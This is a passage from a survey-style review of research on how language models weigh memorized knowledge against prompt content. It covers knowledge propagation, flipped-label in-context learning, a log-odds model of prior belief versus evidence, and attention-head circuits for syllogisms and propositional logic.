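A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model rejected the premise or accepted it and then made a mistake. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two cases in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. They broke each of 1,500 problems into the facts it required, asked the model about each fact ten times, and supplied the facts it got wrong. The supplied facts were true, so rejecting them was not justified. One kind of problem was to name the birthplace of the current British prime minister's spouse, which a model will get wrong if it identifies the wrong prime minister.

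A separate judge model checked both the final answer and whether the written reasoning was consistent with every required fact. The table gives the percentage of these Wikipedia-based questions for which the response passed both checks.

| | No facts supplied | Facts supplied | Facts supplied, longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 6.4 |
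| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 79.6 (o4-mini) |

Facts that let a much smaller Qwen model succeed most of the time barely helped Llama-3.2. Llama-3.2 gave the right final answer on 34% of the questions, more than twice as often as it passed both checks, and Feng and colleagues suggest that some of those answers were lucky. For example, a model could pick the wrong president and still correctly answer where the president's spouse comes from, because both presidents' spouses come from the same place. Qwen3-1.7B has a similar gap between getting the final answer right and passing both checks when it reasons for longer, with 51% of its final answers correct.

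On programming problems, the second kind of failure was more common. o4-mini's reasoning was consistent with the required facts on 77% of these problems, but it produced both consistent reasoning and a working program on only 41%. Supplying facts often helped little in programming or mathematics, probably in part because the models had already learned most of them. We also can't assume that every supplied fact conflicts with something the model has learned, because a model that never gives the right answer may have firmly learned a wrong one or may not have learned any.

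Memory can affect reasoning without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made copies that replaced the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the logic of each question the same. All nine models scored lower on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, scored 7.8 points lower.

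Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the original article, which suggests that the models were not simply skipping the reasoning and reciting what they remembered. Familiarity seems to make a text easier to work with more generally, since most of the models also did worse on less familiar documents when they only had to find an answer stated in the text. Chain of thought did not remove the difference. The version of OLMo-3 trained to reason at length was more accurate than the ordinary version on both kinds of document, but the gap between the two kinds was 2.4 points wider.

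Tighidet and colleagues replaced real details in documents with invented ones and found that accuracy was lowest when they had replaced about half of them. It partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A fully invented document contradicts little that a model knows, so the conflict is greater when real and invented details appear together. The team counted answers recited from memory only in the fully invented documents, where few familiar names remain to prompt a memory. Recitation could therefore still account for some of the errors in the mixed documents.

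## Flipped labels and the effect of model size

In the false-capital experiments, larger models tended to stick to a memorized fact more often than smaller ones when the prompt contradicted it. Experiments with flipped labels seem to show the opposite. Their prompts contain worked examples with systematically reversed labels, and larger models are more likely than small ones to follow these examples.

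### A test in which low accuracy means following the prompt

A short prompt for classifying film reviews might look like this:

```
A warm and funny film -> negative
Two hours of my life wasted -> positive
The acting is superb -> negative
I fell asleep halfway through -> positive
A joy from start to finish ->
```

The examples consistently label praise "negative" and complaints "positive", so a model that follows them should answer "negative" when given praise. To do that, it has to override its semantic prior, its learned expectation about what a word means (here, that "positive" marks praise).

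Researchers usually leave the test answers unflipped, so "positive" still counts as correct for the last review. Suppose a model gets 90% right with ordinary examples. If it ignores the reversed labels, it stays at 90%, and if it guesses, it gets 50%. If it reverses every answer, the 90% it had right become wrong, and its accuracy falls to 10%. With two labels, accuracy below 50% therefore means that the model's answers agree with the flipped examples more often than not. Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model might be guessing, following the examples half the time, or giving every review the same label.

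A small model can give answers that contradict the meaning of the words without applying a reversed rule. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the label "cat", then asked about descriptions of dogs. None of the models got more than 12% right, and Qwen3-8B fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight. The models were repeating the only label in the examples. The flipped-label test avoids this problem if both labels appear in the examples and both kinds of review appear in the test.

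### The original experiments

The standard results come from *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used seven classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and whether one sentence follows from another, but dropped a task with six classes from the flipped-label test. Each prompt in that test had 16 examples per class, 32 in total, and the researchers reversed a growing proportion of the labels.

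Averaged across the tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels reversed to 22.5% with all of them reversed. It therefore gave the reversed label 77.5% of the time. If it had reversed all its answers, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. The small models' accuracy stayed nearly flat, often at or above 50%.

These models are now several generations old, and they differed in more than size. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, had its accuracy fall only to chance, and Wei and colleagues counted it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models give a cleaner comparison because they shared their training data and their sizes are known (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). Their lowest accuracy with every label reversed was 31%.

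A model might also fail this test because it can't learn a rule from examples at all. To check, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless ones, calling negative reviews "foo" and positive ones "bar", which left no semantic prior to override. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, and additional examples helped them less. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models performed around chance, and only the largest did well.

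So part of the size effect is unrelated to overriding the labels' usual meanings. A small model that can't learn "foo" and "bar" from 32 examples has little chance of learning a reversed rule, and its flat accuracy doesn't show how strongly the usual meanings influence its answers. Reversal was still harder than learning new labels. Nearly all the models matched the examples more often with meaningless labels than with flipped ones, and the difference was especially large for medium-sized models.

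### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Flan-PaLM, the version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, learned meaningless labels better than PaLM did, and the gain was largest in the smallest model. But when all the labels were flipped, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves learning from examples and strengthens semantic priors even more. This makes sense because the labels in the training tasks nearly always had their ordinary meanings. But the conclusion can't hold for all instruction-tuned models, because text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, had also been trained on instructions.

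Several of the same researchers then tried to restore the ability. *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) introduced symbol tuning, which trains a model further on classification tasks with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols. The model can then learn what the task is only from the examples. The researchers used 22 datasets and about 30,000 symbols, and none of the training prompts had flipped labels.

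The researchers reversed the test's correct answers as well as the examples, so a higher score means the model followed the flipped labels more often. Symbol tuning raised the score by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, 33.7 in the 62-billion one and 34.0 in the largest. However, these models had started far below chance, and on average they did not end up significantly above it. With only four examples per class, they did about as well as the original PaLM models or slightly better. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary labels and instructions from 63.9% to 57.6%.

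Training on the task also seems to work better than prompting alone. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to answer "No" where they would normally answer "Yes", and vice versa. They did poorly when prompted with examples but much better after fine-tuning, especially when the training prompts included examples.

### Small open models, and a measure that is always zero

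Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and concluded that they can't override the meanings of labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. But this number would be zero whatever the models did. If $y^*$ is the true label, $\tilde y$ the reversed label and $y$ the model's answer, the rate is

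$$P(y = y^* \text{ and } y = \tilde y).$$

The flipped label always differs from the true one, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score zero against the true labels.

The informative figure is the share of answers that match the examples, $P(y = \tilde y)$. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with eight examples, it was 51.6% on IMDB and 52.6% on SST-2, both sets of film reviews. The next table shows accuracy on SST-2 for five of the models as the number of reversed examples grows. The last column is 100 minus the accuracy with eight examples.

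| | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 8 | Matching the examples, with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 33.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 37.0 |

The base Llama model followed the reversed labels on most reviews after eight examples, a quarter of the number Wei and colleagues used. Its accuracy fell by 29 points between four and eight examples, so it showed no sign of having reached a limit. The base model's accuracy also fell further than the instruction-tuned model's on four of the five two-label tasks, as we would expect from the comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM.

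Size had no consistent effect among the Gemma models. The prompts also opened with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which contradicts the reversed examples, so a model that labeled praise "positive" was following the instruction. These results therefore show that small models often don't follow a few reversed examples when an instruction conflicts with them, which is a much weaker claim than saying they can't.

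The falls in accuracy are less informative on tasks with more than two labels. One task replaced each news topic with the next in a cycle of four. The instruction-tuned Llama gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the replacement topic 20.8% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Its remaining answers matched neither, so the examples had disrupted the model's usual classification without teaching it the new one.

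### Adding up prior belief and evidence

The gradual start and steep fall in the base Llama model are what we would expect if each example adds some evidence against a prior belief. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a model follows the examples divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and log-odds of 2 mean about 88%. With $N$ consistent examples, the formula is

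$$\text{log-odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m.$$

The prior belief $b$ is negative when the examples contradict what the model learned in training. The middle term is the evidence from the examples, where $\gamma$ sets how much they count and $\alpha$ makes later examples count less than earlier ones. The last term is the effect of a steering vector added with strength $m$.

Suppose that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, with no steering. The log-odds are then $-6 + \sqrt{N}$.

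| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of following them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The first 16 examples seem to do very little, although they account for four of the six units of evidence needed to reach 50%. The switch looks sudden because a given change in log-odds moves the probability most when it is near 50%. Steering shifts the whole curve. If a vector adds 2, the log-odds become $-4 + \sqrt{N}$, and the model reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36. In general, the switch comes at

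$$N^* = \left[-\frac{am + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested the formula on personas, using up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that a psychopathic character, for example, might give. They also tried flipped labels on financial news, where the model had to learn a rotation of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". This task took many more examples than the personas did, and the formula's predictions correlated with Llama-3.1-8B's behavior on it at 0.96. Llama-3.1-70B switched to the personas after only a few examples, substantially sooner than the smaller models.

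The close fit doesn't show that the model computes anything like this sum. The formula has four adjustable numbers for each model and dataset, and the researchers fitted it to averages over 100 prompts. They tested its predictions on steering strengths left out of the fitting, but not on prompts longer than those used to fit it. The pattern also didn't hold under very strong steering, which pushed answers toward 50%.

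The formula may not hold for long prompts. If evidence keeps accumulating, a model should eventually become almost certain of the flipped labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and filled the prompt with as many examples as it could hold. The models followed flipped labels significantly more often than chance, but their predictions leveled off and stayed much less certain than with ordinary labels. This doesn't refute the formula, because slowly growing evidence could look like a plateau over a limited range, but it does suggest that adding examples won't always make a model almost certain of the flipped labels.

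Liu raises a different objection, based on prompts with several nonsense labels. Given these prompts, models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the sensible answer. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative and rely on meaning instead. But such a learner could just as well infer, correctly, that answers in this prompt come from a list of nonsense words. The result is more of a problem for a version of the theory that considers only the ordinary labels and their reversal.

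### Why larger models respond more to examples

Under the formula, a larger model might switch sooner either because its prior is weaker or because the examples count for more. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured these two factors separately in four sizes of Qwen3. They gave the models 12 examples of tasks such as telling animals from food, once with natural labels and once with the labels swapped. For each version, they computed the log-probability of the label the examples supported minus that of the other label.

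Call the part of this margin that follows the examples $R$ and the part that follows the words' meanings $P$. The two parts work together when the labels are natural and against each other when they are flipped:

$$\text{natural} = R + P, \qquad \text{flipped} = R - P.$$

Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives $R$, and half the difference gives $P$.

| Parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
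|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$, follows the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| $P$, follows the meanings | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Flipped labels, $R - P$ | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Meaningless labels ("foo" and "bar") | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

The semantic prior was 2.6 times as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, so weaker priors do not explain why the larger models switched. The examples' influence grew more, by a factor of 3.6. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it clearly outweighed the prior, making the label that matched the examples about 2.9 times as probable as the other. The last row shows the same improvement when there was no conflicting prior to override.

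Gao and Gao traced $R$ to a large group of attention heads that compare the new item with the earlier examples and copy the labels of those in the same class, much like the false induction heads that mislead a model in its late layers. $P$ came from outside this group. Gao and Gao also found heads that reduce the influence of word meaning, and the combined effect of these heads rose with model size, from 1.7 to 4.0. Some of that rise may be because the search covered more heads in the larger models (640 each) than in the two smaller ones (288 each).

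In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning multiplied both $R$ and $P$ by about 2.5. The flipped margin rose from 0.35 to 0.55, so tuning did not weaken the model's ability to follow flipped labels, although it had in PaLM. The effect of instruction tuning probably depends on the particular training.

There is also a mathematical theory of the size effect, by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* They analyzed very simple transformers that learn a linear rule from examples. A model's size is the number $r$ of features it can use. The best small model keeps only the most important features, and a larger one adds less important ones. If the important features are all that matter for the task, a larger model with $r'$ features has an extra error of roughly

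$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\,(S + \sigma^2),$$

where $M$ is the number of examples, $S$ the strength of the true signal and $\sigma^2$ the amount of random error in the labels. Each additional feature gives the random errors another way to affect the prediction, so larger models suffer more from bad labels.

This explains sensitivity to random mistakes better than it explains flipped labels. The linear model's prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing every label reverses the prediction in a model of any size. Its labels are numbers, so it has no semantic prior. Shi and colleagues did find that larger Llama models lost more accuracy as the proportion of flipped labels rose, but the theory leaves out the competition between semantic priors and prompt labels that makes a full reversal difficult.

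### Reconciling the two size trends

A larger model can have a stronger prior and still follow flipped labels more often if the examples also affect it more. A single example may not outweigh the prior, but enough examples will. Two imaginary models, both with $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, illustrate this. The small one has $b = -2$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, and the large one has $b = -4$ and $\gamma = 1$. The table gives the probability that each follows the prompt.

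| | 1 piece of evidence | 36 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 17% | 60% |
| Large model | 5% | 88% |

The large model keeps to its prior more often after one piece of evidence and follows the prompt more often after 36. This matches the two kinds of experiment fairly well, because a typical false-capital prompt made one false statement and Wei and colleagues gave 32 examples. Repeating the false capital also made the Pythia models much more likely to adopt it. But the numbers in the table are invented, and Bigelow and colleagues did not apply their formula to conflicting facts. A false statement also isn't equivalent to one labeled review, because it supplies an answer the model can copy.

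The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because a single sentence is enough if it makes the task clear. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models an explicit definition, for example a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", and asked for a word related to "doctor". In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the log-probability of "forest" was 8.0 higher than that of "hospital", which makes "forest" about 3,000 times as probable. When the glossary defined a more neutral word as "forest" instead, the average lead was 16.6. The usual meaning of "doctor" therefore still interfered, but it didn't win. (Some of the lead may come from "forest" appearing in the prompt.)

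All 11 models that Wang tested showed interference on average, and it was smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning helped with a stated definition, whereas it had made PaLM less likely to follow reversed examples, possibly because the model has to infer the task from examples but not from a definition. A false sentence about Poland's capital is less clear than either about what the model should do, and a more knowledgeable model has better grounds for treating it as a mistake.

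The two tests also require a model to override different things. To follow flipped labels, a model has to recognize that a review is favorable and then use the other word for it. Better knowledge of language helps with the first step, so it supports the answer the prompt calls for. When the prompt says that London is the capital of Poland, knowing that the capital is Warsaw supports only the competing answer. We therefore expect greater knowledge to help a model follow flipped labels and to make it less likely to accept false facts. Much of the size trend for facts does seem to come from larger models knowing more facts, but none of these experiments separates this explanation from differences in the amount of evidence or the clarity of the task.

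To separate them, researchers could take one family of models and, for both facts and labels, vary the number of contradictions and whether the model is told to accept them. They would also need to test much larger models. The experiments by Gao and by Gao, Liu and Wang stop at 8 or 9 billion parameters and measure the answer without letting the model reason first. A current frontier model could write out "the labels are reversed" before answering, which might make the strength of its semantic prior matter much less.

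Belief bias falls somewhere between the flipped-label and false-capital tests. A syllogism states its premises only once, like a false-capital prompt, but the model is usually told to accept them. Unlike in the flipped-label test, the model also doesn't have to use "valid" in a new sense. That larger models are better at following dozens of flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that size alone would make them less biased in logic.

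## The circuit that completes syllogisms and how world knowledge interferes with it

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied syllogisms directly, whereas experiments with conflicting facts and flipped labels bear on logic only indirectly. They looked for the circuit (the set of components that together do a task) that GPT-2 Medium uses to complete the argument "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They chose this model, which has about 345 million parameters and 24 layers of 16 attention heads each, because accuracy on the task rose sharply between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium.

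### The task and two ways to corrupt it

The correct next word is "C", and its main competitor is the middle term, "B". Kim and colleagues measured the margin between them,

$$\delta = \text{logit}(C) - \text{logit}(B),$$

and counted an answer as correct if $\delta$ was positive. "B" isn't a logical error, though, because "all A are B" is the first premise and so follows from the premises. The margin shows whether the model draws the new conclusion or repeats what it has just read.

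There were three kinds of prompts, with 90 of each. The first kind used random letters. The second used words and true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." The third used words and false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond."

To find the heads involved, they used activation patching with two kinds of corrupted prompt.

| | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are |
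| Middle-term corruption | All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are |
| All-term corruption | All F are G. All G are H. Therefore, all F are |

Middle-term corruption breaks the link between the premises, so "C" no longer follows and "B" becomes the right answer. If restoring a head's original output raises the margin of "C" over "B" again, the head was responding to the repeated B. All-term corruption changes the letters but leaves the logic intact, and the researchers still compare "C" with "B". Restoring a head's original output then raises the margin if the head carries information about C and lowers it if the head carries information about B.

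### From B to C

The model initially favors the wrong letter, "B". The prompt ends with "A are", which also appears in the first premise, where "B" follows it. Heads in layers 9 to 12 attend from the end of the prompt to that first "B" and copy it forward. Kim and colleagues call this "long induction" because the heads match a pair of words instead of a single one.

Four other heads, all induction heads in layers 5 to 7, operate at the second "B" and match it with the first. Head 10 in layer 11 depends on their output. It operates at "C", the first position where both premises are complete, and on average gives 15% of its attention to the second "B", more than to any other position.

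This head suppresses what it attends to. Kim and colleagues multiplied out its fixed matrices for all 26 letters and found that attending to a letter lowers that letter's own score. The head therefore writes something like "not B" into the residual stream at "C". (One of the two suppression heads in GPT-2 small is also head 10 of layer 11, but the models have separate weights, so the shared number is a coincidence.)

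Finally, mover heads bring the result to the end of the prompt. Three heads in layers 14, 15 and 18 attend to "C" and copy information from it, and a head in layer 19 further lowers the score of "B". Two late heads, in layers 17 and 23, still push the output toward "B". At the last position, the stream starts to favor "B" at about layer 10 and "C" at about layer 14.

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and note that it differs from how a trained logician would apply a rule of inference. The model gets to "C" largely by ruling out the letter it has seen twice.

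### Removing the heads

A circuit is necessary if the model does worse without it, and sufficient if the model does as well using only the circuit. To test necessity, Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads with average values, one after another, from the late layers to the early ones. To test sufficiency, they set every head's output to its average value, then restored the circuit's heads from the early layers to the late ones.

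The circuit passed both tests on syllogisms that used letters. The margin fell as heads were removed and returned to its original level when only the circuit's heads were working. The circuit also passed when numbers replaced the letters, or when "Each ... is" replaced "All ... are".

The necessity test is the weaker of the two because it requires only that performance drop, and Kim and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the same number of random heads. Other heads may also compensate for the ones removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that when one suppression head in GPT-2 small is removed, the other often compensates.

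With real words, the circuit was still necessary whether the premises were true or false, but it was sufficient only when they were true. When they were false, restoring the circuit's heads raised the margin but did not return it to its original level. Kim and colleagues suggest that beliefs encoded in other heads play a part.

The result shows that the circuit found with letters leaves out something the model uses when premises are false. It is less clear that the missing part is belief bias. If the other heads had mainly pushed the model toward believable answers, silencing them should have helped it choose "blond". The margin stayed lower without them, so on balance they seem to have supported the correct answer. Some of them may counteract knowledge from the MLP blocks, which the researchers left running. Kim and colleagues don't identify these heads or test whether they are the memory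 heads that favor "Warsaw" over "London".

### Swapping the subject

Another test changed only the subject. For example, if we replace both uses of "men" with "tables" in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are", "mortal" still follows, so a purely formal mechanism should give the same margin as before.

With real words, the swap lowered the margin by 0.66 on average, with a spread of 1.27. With letters, the average drop was 0.00, with a spread of 0.64. Kim and colleagues report the drop with real words as a change of about 300%, which implies an original margin of about 0.22. The swap therefore turned a slight average preference for the correct term into a preference for the middle term.

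If the spreads are standard deviations over 90 prompts, the uncertainty in the average drop for words is about 0.13, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. But the change varies widely across prompts. If the changes followed a normal distribution, the margin would have risen on about 30% of them.

The average change of 0.00 for letters is weak evidence that the mechanism ignores content. Both the original letter and its replacement are arbitrary, so increases and decreases should cancel even in a model that is very sensitive to particular letters. The spread of 0.64 is more informative, since it means that changing an irrelevant letter typically moved the margin by about half a logit in one direction or the other. Changing a word had a larger effect, but the mechanism is somewhat sensitive to content even with letters.

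The test supports the claim that the meaning of the words affects the answer. It doesn't show which components are responsible, because it changed the prompt and not individual heads. It also doesn't yet show that knowledge causes errors, since the original subjects had been helping the model choose the correct term, perhaps because a word like "men" is already associated with "mortal".

### Other valid forms

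Kim and colleagues then tested the same circuit on all 15 syllogism forms that are valid even if the categories have no members. They checked whether the circuit was necessary, whether it was sufficient, and whether the average margin was positive.

| Conditions met | Forms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 67% to 84% |
| Necessary, with a positive margin | 3 | 53% to 59% |
| Necessary and sufficient, without a positive margin | 1 | 43% |
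| Necessary only | 2 | 18% to 22% |
| None | 5 | 4% to 24% |

They conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for every syllogism form on which GPT-2 Medium reaches 60% accuracy. The model reaches that accuracy on four of the five forms without negation and none of the ten with it. On eight of the 15 forms, it chose the middle term more often than the correct one, so it hasn't learned syllogistic reasoning in general.

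The order of the terms may explain some of the failures. In "All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no A are", the model again has an "A are B" to repeat, but "C" now comes before the second "B". A transformer like GPT-2 can't look ahead, so its processing at "C" can't take the second "B" into account, and the suppression head can't do there what it does in the original argument. Accuracy on the four forms with this order was between 4% and 24%. Order can't be the whole explanation, because the model reached 68% on one form in which "C" also precedes the second "B" but there is no "A are B" to copy.

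### Other models

Kim and colleagues found similar patterns of suppression in larger GPT-2 models, though more heads contributed and their roles were harder to separate. They suspect that world knowledge has a stronger influence in these models. GPT-2 XL did worse than the next smaller model on syllogisms written with letters and better on those written with words, which fits this but doesn't establish it.

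They also tested seven models from other families. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 12 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 99 | 40 | 51 |
| Pythia-1B | 30 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 81 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 99 | 90 |

The two smallest Pythia models showed no stable mechanism. The larger two and Llama had a pattern compatible with GPT-2 Medium's. In the Qwen models, suppression happens at the last position instead of at "C". Kim and colleagues picked out each model's suppression head by hand, so the resemblance between families is only suggestive. A compatible pattern doesn't guarantee good performance, since Pythia-1B got only 30% of the syllogisms with letters right.

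If world knowledge interfered with the circuit as belief bias suggests, models should do worse when the premises are false. Llama and Qwen did, by 6 to 11 points. But three of the Pythia models did better, including Pythia-1B, whose accuracy rose from 31% to 43%. With 90 prompts of each kind, a 12-point difference at this level of accuracy could easily be chance, and so could most of the others. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B's drop from 99% to 90% is clearly unlikely to be chance.

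The comparison is also an imperfect test of belief bias. When the premises are true, both candidate answers are believable, since men are both humans and mortal. In the example about pilots, only "people" is believable. The two sets of prompts differ in how attractive the wrong answer is, and they also contain different words.

A model choosing at random between the two terms would get 50%, so scores close to zero need some explanation. A model that copies strongly and suppresses weakly would keep choosing the middle term. This happens during training on a related task with repeated names. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters and found that copying the repeated name develops first, which takes accuracy below chance. Accuracy recovers as a suppressing head develops. Transplanting the mature head's weights into the early model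 moved the margin a substantial part of the way to its final value. Pythia-160M eventually develops such a head for names but still got every letter syllogism wrong, so learning to suppress a repeated name doesn't automatically help with syllogisms.

### The same heads could produce an invalid conclusion

Kim and colleagues tested only valid arguments, so they could not observe whether their model would accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

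The circuit would go wrong on some invalid syllogisms. "All A are B" and "Some B are C" don't imply that all A are C, but B again appears twice and C once, in the same order as before. A model that suppresses the repeated term and copies the remaining one would complete "Therefore, all A are" with "C".

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) make this objection to circuit studies of reasoning in general in *Position*, and list Kim and colleagues' study among their examples. They combine two known mechanisms. The first suppresses a name that has already occurred twice and outputs the other name, and the second, an induction head, continues from there. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," the two mechanisms together produce "Sam made dinner", which is valid. If the second premise is instead "Sam made dinner", they produce "Ann had lunch", which is a fallacy.

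They tried 7,600 prompts of each form on 13 base models (models without post-training) with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most models completed most prompts of both forms in exactly this way. This shows that a correct conclusion is poor evidence of sensitivity to validity, even in models nearly a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Medium, though it doesn't prove that the models used those two mechanisms.

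Chan and colleagues also argue that a base model's mistakes aren't reasoning errors, because its training rewards likely text rather than correct answers. They warn against extending results from base models to assistants. Kim and colleagues examined a GPT-2 Medium model fine-tuned on argumentative texts and found almost the same activation patterns, but this kind of fine-tuning is very different from training a model to follow instructions.

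### Circuits in larger models

Later studies have found circuits for harder problems. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studied Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A typical problem gave the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", stated that A and D were true and B was false, and asked about C. After seeing four or six worked examples, the models had to write a short proof beginning with the relevant fact, "A is true". Suppressing repeated letters isn't enough to solve this problem, because A and B occur equally often.

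In the 9-billion-parameter model, the researchers found four groups of heads that work in sequence:

1. Some heads locate the rule that the question is about.
2. Others move information about that rule to the end of the prompt.
3. Others find the relevant facts.
4. The last group picks the letter with which the proof should begin.

They then let only 13 heads respond to the question and froze every other head at the output it produced for a different question. The 13 heads scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is the model's original margin and −1 is the margin with no working circuit. Removing any one of the four groups of heads lowered the score to 0.17 or less. Swapping the truth values of the facts mainly affected the heads that find facts, which is better evidence of sensitivity to logical content than anything in the syllogism study. The 27-billion-parameter model also had heads that responded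 to the difference between "and" and "or".

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this work to 11 logical rules in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered "True" or "False" without writing out any reasoning. Information from the stated facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the researchers put the expression before the facts. On harder problems, the stated facts kept more influence in the late layers. The researchers also identified three types of attention heads. Removing the top-ranked heads of all three types cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, close to chance. In Mistral-7B, removing other heads also seriously hurt performance, so the heads' roles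 are less distinct in that model.

The analysis covered only problems that a model got right in both the original and the corrupted version. When the facts came first, these made up between 35% and 77% of the problems, depending on the model. The account therefore covers successful reasoning but not what happens when a model fails, which an explanation of belief bias needs to include.

Written reasoning has circuits of its own. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, examined five models, the largest of them Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models were least certain at three kinds of decision: which premise to use, when to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. For each one, the researchers copied head outputs from a clean run into a corrupted one and computed

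$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin between the token that is correct in the clean run and the one that is correct in the corrupted run. A value of 1 means that patching restores the original behavior completely. About 3% of the heads restored nearly all of it for choosing premises and rules, and 60% to 85% for deciding when to stop.

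Removing a similar share of heads, chosen from those involved in all three decisions, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to nearly zero on the researchers' own problems. The models still produced text in the right format, but the steps no longer made sense. Removing random heads did much less harm. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were harder to isolate, probably because several of them carry the same information and can replace one another. Part of the damage may come from the method, since setting a head to zero can put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

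These three studies make it more plausible that large models have identifiable mechanisms for using stated premises. They provide little evidence about how knowledge interferes with those mechanisms, because the problems used to find the heads contain letters instead of terms the models have knowledge about. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, studied validity judgments in models with up to 35 billion parameters, but used patching to find where an artificial prefix changed the answer, and does not claim to have found the circuit behind the judgment. None of this work identifies heads that cause a model to judge a conclusion valid because it is believable.

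## How models represent validity and truth in nearly the same way

Circuit studies look for the components that carry out reasoning, while Bertolazzi and colleagues compared how models represent two judgments: that an argument is valid and that a statement is true. They propose that these representations overlap, so a model partly mistakes a conclusion's truth for the argument's validity.

### A direction for "valid" and a direction for "true"

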